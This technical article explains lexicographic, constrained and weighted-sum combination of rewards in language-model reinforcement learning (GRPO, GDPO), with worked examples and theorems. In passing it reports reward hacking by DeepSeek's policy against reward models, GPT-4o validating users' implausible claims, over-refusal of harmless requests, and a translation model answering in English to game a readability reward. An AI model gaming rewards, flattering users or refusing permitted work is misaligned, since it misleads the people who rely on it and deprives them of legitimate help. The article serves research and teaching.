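# Lexicographic and constrained optimisation of rewards in language-model training, and when priority orders break down

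## Training a language model on several rewards at once

Lexicographic and constrained optimisation are two methods for training a language model on several rewards at once when some matter more than others. A lexicographic method compares candidates on the most important reward first and uses the next only to break ties. A constrained method maximises one reward while keeping others within set limits. Both are alternatives to the simpler method of training on the sum of all the rewards.

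These methods belong to post-training, the stage at which developers take a model that already predicts text well and change how it answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual vocabulary. The prompt is the text given to the model, and the response is the text it produces, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. If the model is given the same prompt sixteen times, it may produce sixteen different responses, some right and some wrong.

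In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own responses rather than copying answers supplied by developers. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. For language models, the reward usually applies to the whole response rather than to individual words.

### Where the rewards come from

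A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another language model has picked the better of two responses to the same prompt, and it learns to give the chosen response the higher number. It can score qualities that nobody has written a rule for, such as whether an explanation is useful.

Other rewards come from an ordinary program. For a maths problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. This works only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

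The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with both program-checked rewards, for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models, for general requests (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). The developers did not use neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because they had seen the policy exploit them in long training runs. This is called reward hacking, in which the policy learns to produce text that scores well without being good. For the same reason, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last stage of training.

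A common safeguard is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. With x for the prompt, y for the response and r for the reward, the policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

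where π_ref is the reference model, usually a saved copy from before the training began, and β sets how much drift costs. To estimate the divergence, one draws responses from the current policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. A response that has gone from a probability of 1 per cent to 2 per cent contributes ln 2, or about 0.69.

β varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes an earlier mathematics model from the same company, reports 0.04. Guo and colleagues used 0.001 for R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty limited only the drift since the last replacement. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models have since dropped the penalty because program-checked rewards are harder to exploit and long runs need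 room for exploration.

### What one training step does

The algorithm behind much of this work is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G responses to one prompt and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. The advantage of response i, the number that tells the training step how strongly to make that response more or less likely, is

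$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. One step then goes as follows.

1. The current policy writes G responses to each prompt in a batch. R1-Zero's training used 16 responses to each of 32 questions.
2. The scoring procedure gives every response a reward.
3. The formula turns the rewards in each group into advantages.
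4. The optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable, responses with a negative one become less probable, and an advantage of zero gives no push either way. A clipping rule limits how much a single step can gain by shifting the probability of any one token.

If a group of four responses has three correct ones, each with a reward of 1, and one wrong one with a reward of 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response therefore gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73.

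Three properties of the formula matter when r combines several rewards. First, the advantage depends only on how a response's reward compares with the others in its group. Adding 10 to every reward therefore changes nothing, and neither does multiplying every reward by 10, because the standard deviation grows by the same factor. Second, when all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Third, every token in a response receives the same advantage, so if the total reward is low for the group, training makes sound reasoning less likely along with the faulty formatting around it.

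*OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimated standard deviation depends on the software's convention. For two responses with rewards 0 and 1, dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size gives advantages of ±1, and dividing by the group size minus one gives ±0.71, but the ordering is the same.

### Why developers score qualities separately

Developers commonly want a response to be correct, helpful, safe, in the right format and no longer than necessary. They score these qualities separately in part because they have to measure them in very different ways. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, look for the required tags and count tokens, but helpfulness and safety each need a different kind of judgement. For R1, Guo and colleagues trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses and applied it only to the final summary that the user reads. They trained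 the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe, and applied it to the whole response, including the reasoning before the summary.

The rewards also conflict. In the statistical terms of *CorrGRPO* (2026), two rewards may rise together across a policy's responses, or one may rise as the other falls. The best-documented conflict in reasoning models is between length and correctness. During R1-Zero's training, its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent while its responses grew steadily longer, although length was not rewarded. A reward for brevity pushes the other way. However, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, survey work on "overthinking", in which models produce long and redundant reasoning even for trivial questions, and find that very long reasoning does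 not consistently improve results. The best length depends on the task, so the same length reward can remove redundant reasoning on one prompt and necessary reasoning on another.

Training for helpfulness, as reward models measure it, has its own side effects. People tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted responses, and Lambert describes models that became wordy when trained on that preference. The problem led two public evaluations to add a correction for length. Helpfulness can also conflict with correctness. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model validate users' implausible claims about themselves, and Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour when it gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy. Safety and helpfulness conflict in over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests.

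Developers sometimes accept lower performance to meet another goal. DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly lowered performance in their tests, but they kept the reward because readers prefer text in one language.

Format is a less obvious case because it can help or hinder. A program must find a maths answer before it can check it, so R1's training required the final answer in a set place, such as a box. A correct answer in the wrong place may be marked wrong. Other format rules, such as putting the reasoning between tags, don't affect whether the answer is right.

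### Adding the rewards together

GRPO needs one number per response. The standard approach, as *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) sets it out, is to give each reward a fixed weight and add:

$$r=w_1r_1+w_2r_2+\cdots+w_nr_n$$

The summed reward then goes into the advantage formula. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe summing first and normalising afterwards as the general practice, though their own method normalises each reward separately before adding. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) states that a single reward can represent correctness, format, fluency, safety and user preference only as a weighted sum. This fairly describes what most developers do, but it is slightly too strong, because a conditional rule can also turn several scores into one number.

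A reward's scale can act as its weight. R1's training added the accuracy and format rewards with equal weight. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of Korean-language reasoning, gave +2 for a correct answer and −2 for a wrong one, but +1 for following the format and −1 for breaking it. This scale gives correctness twice the influence of format, so a correct answer in broken format (+1 in total) scores higher than a wrong answer in good format (−1).

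With equal weights it may not. Suppose a designer wants correctness first, then format, then length, and the policy writes four responses to a maths prompt:

- A is correct, in good format, and 3,000 tokens long.
- B is correct, in good format, and 6,000 tokens long.
- C is wrong, in good format, and 500 tokens long.
- D is correct, in broken format, and 2,000 tokens long. Its reasoning tags are missing, but the checking program can still find the answer.

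The correctness and format rewards are each 1 or 0. The length reward is 1 minus the token count divided by 8,000, so shorter responses score higher. The last column gives the GRPO advantage, calculated using a group mean of 2.141 and a population standard deviation of 0.332.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.625 | 2.625 | +1.46 |
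| B | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 | +0.33 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.9375 | 1.9375 | −0.61 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.75 | −1.18 |

The wrong answer C gets a higher total reward than the correct answer D. D scores one point more on correctness but one point less on format, so the totals differ only because of length, the reward the designer ranked last, on which C scores 0.9375 and D scores 0.75. This is a reversal, a case in which training favours a response that scores lower on a higher-ranked reward.

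Correctness alone would have given D an advantage of +0.58 and C an advantage of −1.73. With the summed reward, the training step makes both answers less likely and pushes harder against D, the correct one. An answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in its group. If the policy had written only C and D, C's reward would have been above the mean, and training would have made the wrong answer more likely.

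The designer can state the intended priority through weights, an order or constraints. Doubling the weight on correctness raises D's score to 2.75 and leaves C's at 1.9375, so D now ranks above C, as intended. An order compares the responses on correctness first, uses format only to break ties on correctness, and uses length only to break ties on both. This ranks them A, B, D, C. With constraints, the designer might ask for the highest possible rate of correct answers, provided that at least 95 per cent of responses keep the format and the average length stays below 4,000 tokens. In training, an adjustable penalty on each broken limit (a multiplier) can enforce this. Such a length limit applies even where the extra tokens would have produced a correct answer.

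## What a priority order demands, compared with weights and constraints

A lexicographic order ranks responses the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only for words that share the first. Suppose a designer numbers n rewards by importance, with r₁ at the top. Response y ranks above response y′ if, for some position k,

$$r_1(y)=r_1(y'),\ \ldots,\ r_{k-1}(y)=r_{k-1}(y')\quad\text{and}\quad r_k(y)>r_k(y').$$

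A priority order ranks two responses by the first reward on which they differ and ignores the rewards below it. For the maths prompt in the running example, this rule ranked the four responses A, B, D, C.

### When weights reproduce the order

A weighted sum gives the same ranking if the weights are far enough apart. Let δᵢ be the smallest non-zero gap between two values that reward i can take, and let Rᵢ be its range, the highest value minus the lowest. Now take two responses that tie on every reward above rᵢ and differ on rᵢ. The response with the higher rᵢ gains at least wᵢδᵢ in the sum. The other response can win back, at most, the whole range of every lower reward. The sum therefore always agrees with the order if, for each reward except the last,

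$$w_i\,\delta_i>\sum_{j>i}w_j\,R_j.$$

In the running example, the smallest gap in correctness and in format is 1, and all three rewards have a range of 1. If length has a weight of 1, format needs a weight above 1. With 2 for format, correctness needs a weight above 2 + 1 = 3. Weights of 4 for correctness, 2 for format and 1 for length meet both conditions. The total scores are then 6.625 for A, 6.25 for B, 4.75 for D and 2.9375 for C, which gives the intended order A, B, D, C.

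Doubling only the weight on correctness (2, 1, 1) also ranked these four responses correctly, but it leaves no margin for responses longer than 8,000 tokens, where the length reward turns negative and its range grows. A correct, badly formatted response of 10,000 tokens then scores 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, less than C's 1.9375. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 preserve the priority order up to 16,000 tokens.

The weights grow quickly as the list of rewards gets longer or the gaps between reward values get smaller. With ten rewards that are each 1 or 0, if the lowest weight is 1 and the weight doubles at every rank, the top weight is 512. If correctness is the share of 100 software tests that a program passes, its smallest gap is 0.01, so its weight in the running example must exceed 300 instead of 3.

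### From responses to policies

Training changes a policy, so the designer needs to rank policies as well as responses. The usual measure is the average of each reward over the prompts and the policy's responses, Jᵢ(π) = E[rᵢ(x, y)]. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2023), define the lexicographic order of policies by comparing J₁ first, then J₂, and so on. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describe the best policy by elimination, keeping only the policies with the highest J₁, then only those among them with the highest J₂, and so on.

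Weights that rank every response correctly can still rank policies wrongly. Suppose policy P always writes D, the correct answer in broken format, while policy Q writes A nine times in ten and the wrong answer C once in ten. P has an accuracy of 100 per cent and Q has 90 per cent, so P ranks first under the priority order. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, however, P averages 4.75 and Q averages 6.26, because Q's better format in nine responses outweighs its error in the tenth.

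A weight on correctness above about 19.1 would fix this case. If Q wrote C only once in a hundred responses, the weight would have to exceed 187.8, and the required weight grows without limit as the errors become rarer. A single response is either correct or incorrect, but a policy's accuracy can fall anywhere in between, so two policies can differ in accuracy by an arbitrarily small amount. A designer who puts "correctness first" therefore has to decide whether the rule applies to individual answers or to accuracy rates, because finite weights can express only the former.

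Skalse and Abate prove this in general. If a single reward reproduces a ranking of policies built from several rewards, then a fixed weighting of those rewards reproduces it too. No weighting reproduces the lexicographic ranking, so no single reward does either, except in degenerate cases such as two rewards that always rank policies the same way.

Their theorem concerns the whole ranking of policies. Finding a reward that puts one chosen policy on top is much easier. Even equal weights do this in the running example, because A has both the highest rank and the highest sum. Skalse and Abate care about the rest of the ranking because learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies, such as P and Q, correctly.

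### Continuous rewards and Debreu's theorem

The same difficulty affects single responses when the higher-priority reward is continuous, like the score from a reward model. Suppose helpfulness ranks first and brevity second, both scored from 0 to 1, with weights of 1,000 and 1. Response A is 0.0005 more helpful than response B, but A scores 0 for brevity and B scores 1. A gains 0.5 from helpfulness and loses 1 from brevity, so B wins despite being less helpful. Raising the weight on helpfulness only shrinks the helpfulness gap at which this happens.

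Replacing the weighted sum with a more complex formula would not help. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no real-valued utility function can represent a lexicographic preference over two real-valued goods. This means no rule can give every pair of quantities a number so that better pairs always get higher numbers.

Suppose a real-valued function u represented the priority order. For every quantity x of the first good, u(x, 1) would be greater than u(x, 0), so there would be an interval between them. A larger x beats a smaller one whatever the quantity of the second good, so its whole interval would lie higher, and no two intervals would overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so every real number x would have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

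Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so there is always a smallest gap between values and the theorem does not strictly apply. If a reward model's score moves in steps of 0.001, a weight just over 1,000 gives it strict priority over one other reward with a range of 1. Another way around the theorem is to give up real numbers. Rizza constructs utility functions for the lexicographic order of the plane in number systems that include infinitely small quantities, but a training algorithm such as GRPO needs an ordinary number for each response.

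### Which assumption the order gives up

Expected utility theory explains where the single number comes from in the first place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, meaning options that lead to various outcomes with given probabilities. A policy is a lottery over responses. They proved that ranking lotteries by the average of one number is possible exactly when the preferences meet four conditions:

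- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if q lies between p and r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

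A lexicographic order breaks only Continuity. Because D ranks between A and C, Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to rank equal to D. But any chance of C lowers accuracy below 100 per cent and puts the mixture below D, and a mixture with no chance of C is just A, which ranks above D. The mathematician Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences which meet the other three conditions still have an expected utility, but this utility is a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

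*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends Hausner's theorem to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, in which each action leads to a new state and earns a reward. The paper adds a condition called Memorylessness, which requires that what has already happened does not affect the ranking of what may follow. The result is a list of rewards that accumulate over the steps, with the totals compared lexicographically.

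Hausner's theorem does not specify how long the list must be, but two numbers are enough under a simple condition called Safety First. The condition supposes one outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. Options are then ranked first by the probability of avoiding that outcome and, if those probabilities are equal, by the expected reward given that it is avoided. In one illustration, an agent gives up a high reward when the route to it is riskier than the alternative, but pursues the reward when both routes are equally safe.

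In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy that never randomises is best from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove, without assuming Continuity, that finite lexicographic processes keep this property if later rewards are discounted. Constrained problems lose it because they also violate Independence.

### What goes wrong with an average limit

Suppose the policy has only two possible responses to a hard prompt. B is correct and takes 6,000 tokens, while C is wrong and takes 500. The designer asks for the highest accuracy at an average length of no more than 4,000 tokens. Always writing B would exceed the limit, so the best policy writes B about 64 per cent of the time and C otherwise, which brings the average to 4,000. The same user therefore gets a right or wrong answer at random.

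If half of the prompts are now easy ones with a correct answer of 500 tokens, always writing B on the hard prompts gives an overall average of only 3,250 tokens. This is within the limit, so the best policy does that. The best way to answer the hard prompt thus depends on what other people ask. This violates Independence. "Always C" beats "always B" when the hard prompt stands alone, because only C keeps within the limit, but mixing both with the same easy prompts reverses the result. A lexicographic order with correctness first chooses B in both situations.

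Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, works through a similar problem with two states, left and right. The agent must maximise one reward, the objective, while keeping the average of a second reward at or above zero. Starting on the right earns 1 on both rewards. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which gains 1 on the objective and loses 1 on the constrained reward. If the agent starts on the left 60 per cent of the time, it should stay there with probability 1/3. If it starts there 80 per cent of the time, it should stay with probability 3/4. In the 60 per cent case, randomising earns an average of 0.8 on the objective, compared with 0.4 for the best non-random policy that meets the constraint. He also notes that randomised decisions are hard to defend where people expect accountability or an explanation.

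Szepesvári explains why a weighted sum with a fixed penalty per token, even one set to the ideal multiplier, is not enough to solve a constrained problem. On the hard prompt, B gains one unit of correctness over C and uses 5,500 more tokens, so the two score the same when the penalty is 1/5,500 per token. At a lower penalty the best policy always writes B, and at a higher one it always writes C. At exactly 1/5,500, every mixture scores the same as always writing B or always writing C, so maximising the summed reward does not single out the 64 per cent mixture.

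### Which reward wins under a constraint

In a constrained problem, the constraint ranks above the objective. Under Skalse and Abate's definition, only progress towards the threshold improves a policy's rank while it breaks the constraint, and only the objective counts among policies that meet it. If the problem is to "maximise helpfulness subject to a limit on length", length outranks helpfulness until the policy meets the limit, and after that it has no effect. The wording can mislead because it sounds as though helpfulness comes first, and Shakerinava and colleagues, following common usage, describe constrained problems as maximising a "primary utility".

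The next table compares four invented policies under three rules: a lexicographic order with helpfulness above length, a constraint that limits the average length to 4,000 tokens, and a weighted sum that adds twice the helpfulness to the length reward from the running example.

| Policy | Helpfulness | Average tokens | Rank by order | Rank under the limit | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
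| W | 0.90 | 4,200 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| X | 0.80 | 3,900 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 0.79 | 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Z | 0.50 | 3,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Each rule has a different winner. Under the limit, W's 200 extra tokens put it below Z, which is far less helpful. This reverses the intended order if the designer regards helpfulness as the primary reward. X also beats Y under the limit because it is 0.01 more helpful, although Y uses about a quarter as many tokens as X. Y ranks first under the weighted sum because its large saving in length makes up for a small loss of helpfulness.

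A constraint resembles a lexicographic order in which the constrained reward comes first but stops counting at the threshold. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari used such an order in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning* (1998), an early paper on learning with ordered rewards. Their example is a hungry donkey between two plates of food. If it goes to eat from one plate, a thief may take the food from the other, so it never moves and eventually starves. They rank policies first by how much the donkey eats, but cap this reward at the amount it needs to survive. All policies that keep it alive then tie, and the number of stolen plates decides between them. Without the cap, policies would rarely tie, so the second reward would rarely matter.

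*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) treats constraints in general as a special case of lexicographic order. In its simulated cancer treatment, the first reward is the patient's average white blood cell count, capped at 5, and the second is a smaller tumour. Treatment lowers the cell count as it shrinks the tumour, so the cap sets how low the doctor should let the count fall.

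This is consistent with the finding that constrained problems break Independence and lexicographic ones don't, because the cap applies at a different point in each. Hüyük and colleagues cap the reward of each course of treatment and then average over patients, which gives an ordinary lexicographic problem. A limit on average length applies the cap after averaging, so short responses can make up for long ones. On the hard prompt, a limit of 4,000 tokens for each response, ranked above correctness, would lead the policy to write C every time instead of mixing B and C. Gabor and colleagues likewise warn that their capped version only approximates the original constrained problem and may miss its best solutions.

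### The case for strict order and the case for trade-offs

A strict order suits a reward that should not be reduced for any gain in a less important one. In a path-finding example, Shakerinava and colleagues compare three ways of keeping an agent out of a dangerous area while it tries to reach a target quickly. A penalty for time spent in the area gives a short path that cuts through it. A limit on the risk gives the same path if the limit is above zero and a fully safe path if it is zero. Lexicographic order, with safety first, gives the safe path without the need to choose a penalty or limit.

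A lexicographic order has a greater advantage over a constraint when nobody knows how much safety is possible. If some risk is unavoidable, no policy can meet a limit of zero risk, but a lexicographic order still ranks the safest available policy first. Skalse and colleagues make this argument for using ordered rewards to encode safety. A lexicographic order also needs no exchange rate between rewards. Multiplying any one reward by 10 leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, whereas in a weighted sum it would multiply that reward's influence by 10.

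Under a strict priority order, the smallest gain on a higher reward outweighs any loss on a lower one. If correctness ranks above brevity, a policy that is right 80.1 per cent of the time beats one that is right 80.0 per cent of the time, even if its answers are five times as long. When the higher reward is an imperfect estimate, such as a reward model's score, a difference that small may be noise. Shakerinava and colleagues regard lexicographic objectives as appropriate only where people cannot trade one goal against another, and accept that such cases may be less common in practice.

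Rewards further down the list may also be harder to learn. In *Multi-objective Linear Reinforcement Learning with Lexicographic Rewards*, Xue, Bu and colleagues (2025) prove upper limits on how much less reward an algorithm earns while learning than the best policy would. For the reward in position i, the limit includes the factor 1 + λ + … + λⁱ⁻¹, where λ measures the trade-off between conflicting rewards. If λ is 2, the limit for the third reward is seven times that for the first. These limits cover the worst case in a simplified mathematical setting, so actual losses may be much smaller.

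Real decisions can combine strict priority with trade-offs. Hüyük and colleagues studied about 2.45 million comparisons implied by the allocation of donated livers in the United States in 2019. They measured need by expected survival without a transplant, and benefit by the extra days a transplant would add. A model with a single reward traded need against benefit at a constant rate, so a large enough benefit could always outweigh greater need. In a model with two ordered rewards, the rate was nearly constant for differences in need of up to 60 days, but above 65 days no benefit could make up the difference. This fits American practice, where the sickest patients receive offers first and doctors may then decline an organ to wait for a better match. The ordered model includes a slack for each reward, a difference too small to count, so that it can leave close cases to the next reward.

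## Why reward weights fail to set priorities in group-based training

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 rank the four responses in the running example in the designer's order. But GRPO trains on advantages, not on the weighted totals, and converting the totals to advantages loses much of the information in the weights.

### What GRPO loses by adding first

Liu and colleagues show the loss in a very small case, with two responses to a prompt and two rewards that are each 1 or 0. The rewards could be correctness and format. Each response then has a total of 0, 1 or 2. With the group size minus one in the standard deviation, GRPO gives these advantages:

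- Totals of 0 and 1 lie 0.5 either side of their mean. The standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71.
- Totals of 0 and 2 lie 1 either side of their mean. The standard deviation is 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71.
- Totals of 1 and 2 give the same result as 0 and 1.
- Equal totals give two advantages of zero.

Six possible pairs of totals therefore lead to only two outcomes, and a response that wins on both rewards is reinforced no more strongly than one that wins on only one. This happens because the difference between the totals is divided by their standard deviation. *CorrGRPO* points out that the variance of a sum includes the covariance between its parts, so when both rewards favour the same response, the divisor grows along with the difference.

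Weights cannot restore the information that normalisation removes from a group of two responses. With a weight of 4 on correctness and 2 on format, the possible totals are 0, 2, 4 and 6, but any two unequal totals still give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. The weights only determine which response gets the positive advantage. Larger groups preserve more of the spacing between totals.

Adding the rewards loses information too. With equal weights, a correct answer in broken format and a wrong answer in good format both total 1, so they can't be distinguished in any later step. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, prove the same for continuous rewards, which they use to train models that write image captions. Once the other responses in the group are fixed, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total. This is a problem for a designer who ranks correctness first, but not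 for one who chose the weights as exchange rates between the rewards and wants equal totals to count equally.

### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues, most of them at the chip company NVIDIA, proposed an alternative in January 2026 called Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It normalises each reward within the group before adding. For response j and reward k, with weight w_k,

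$$A_{k,j}=\frac{r_{k,j}-\mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1},\ldots,r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1},\ldots,r_{k,G})},\qquad A_j=\sum_k w_k A_{k,j}.$$

GDPO then subtracts the mean of A_j over the whole batch of prompts and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the advantages at a similar size however many rewards there are. Without this step, some of the team's runs failed to converge.

In the two-response case, a response that wins on one reward now gets +0.71, and a response that wins on both gets +1.41. But GDPO doesn't preserve every distinction. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each response totals 1. With equal weights, GDPO gives all three an advantage of zero, because the normalised values for the two rewards are opposites and cancel. Liu and colleagues state that the advantages are non-zero. Unequal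 weights would separate the responses, but they would also do so under GRPO.

GDPO also does not inherently favour the primary reward. The next table shows its results, with equal weights, for the four responses from the running example, where A and B are correct, C is wrong but very short, and D is correct but in a broken format. The GDPO column gives the sum before the batch step, which changes the scale but not the signs.

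| Response | Correctness | Format | Length | GDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.58 | +0.58 | −0.06 | +1.09 | +1.46 |
| B | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.55 | −0.40 | +0.33 |
| C | −1.73 | +0.58 | +1.18 | +0.03 | −0.61 |
| D | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.43 | −0.72 | −1.18 |

Unlike GRPO, GDPO makes the wrong answer C slightly more likely and the correct answer B less likely. The length scores vary less within this group than the correctness scores, and GDPO removes that difference by dividing each reward by its own spread.

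Weights of 4, 2 and 1 restore the intended order in this group, but under GDPO they no longer guarantee it, because GDPO penalises a violation more heavily the rarer it is. Suppose that in a group of sixteen responses, eight are correct and only one has broken format. After normalisation, a correct answer scores 2 points more than a wrong one on correctness, and good format scores 4.13 points more than broken format. The weights raise these gaps to 8 points for correctness and about 8.3 for format. If the badly formatted response is correct and all the lengths are equal, it ranks below every wrong answer.

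Separate normalisation helps when the important reward varies less than the others. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proposed normalising each reward before adding them in *MO-GRPO*, without the batch step. They prove that if the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is very large, each reward's correlation with the GRPO advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training follows the second reward and almost ignores the first.

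They then trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, and scored 0.99 for readability. When they normalised each reward separately, accuracy ended at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. A language model acting as judge preferred these translations to those of the original model 68.8 per cent of the time, but preferred GRPO's only 35.6 per cent of the time.

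### Results on tool calling and code

Liu and colleagues first compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, in which a model chooses a software function and fills in its parameters. They trained the 1.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 4,000 examples for 100 steps, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. The table shows averages over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a public test of tool use.

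| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B | None | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO did better on both measures, though on the larger model its lead in format was only 0.6 percentage points. The variant that skips the division was a natural alternative because it gives advantages of ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1 and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2. It learned correctness about as well as GDPO during training but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The reward scales may also have contributed, since the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. When every response in a group has the same correctness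 score, standard GRPO scales up a difference in format, while the variant leaves it small.

Other comparisons are mixed. *CorrGRPO* compared GRPO and GDPO on code generation with seven rewards and four model sizes. Their average pass rates differed by no more than 0.2 points at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest. In *Two is better than one* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model stayed near its peak accuracy when the rewards were normalised separately, but its accuracy gradually fell when they were added before normalisation. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' training logs, reports that four GDPO variants all failed to beat the existing method, and attributes this to dilution of the correctness signal. One of those runs was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence about GDPO.

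### The maths test and the weight sweep

The tool-calling rewards mostly rose together. To study conflicting rewards, Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Each reward was either 1 or 0, the two were weighted equally, and each group had 16 responses.

For DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small model derived from R1, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more so under GDPO. After about 400 steps of GRPO, correctness began to fall again and the longest responses became much longer.

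On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the hardest of the five tests for two of the three models, GDPO beat GRPO on accuracy and length for every model. Neither method matched the models' accuracy before training. DeepSeek-R1-7B, for example, fell from 55.4 per cent to 53.1 per cent with GDPO and 50.2 per cent with GRPO. Before training, 85.6 per cent of its responses were over the length limit. Both methods slightly improved this model's average accuracy across all five tests, so shorter responses reduced accuracy mainly on the hardest problems.

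The obvious response is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1, trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with four different weights on length, and obtained these results on AIME:

| Weight on length | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
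| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed the share of responses over the limit. Only a weight of 0.25 raised it clearly, to a level still far below the original 85.6 per cent. GRPO's accuracy rose at each step, so the weights had some effect, but accuracy never reached the untrained model's level. The exam has 30 problems and the team sampled 16 responses to each, so a difference of 0.2 points is about one response.

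### Why an easy reward wins whatever its weight

Lowering the weight on length from 0.75 to 0.25 does not change the ranking of any two responses. At either weight, a correct short answer comes first, then a correct long one, a wrong short one and a wrong long one. Training still gives up accuracy for brevity, even though any weight below 1 ranks single responses in the intended priority order.

One reason is that many groups contain no difference in correctness. Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to a hard problem, one within the length limit and three over it. GRPO gives the short answer an advantage of +1.73 and each long one −0.58. These numbers are the same for a length weight of 1, 0.25 or 0.01, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. The length reward therefore has its full influence whenever the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong.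 When they are all wrong, the policy learns to be brief on the problems that may most need long reasoning.

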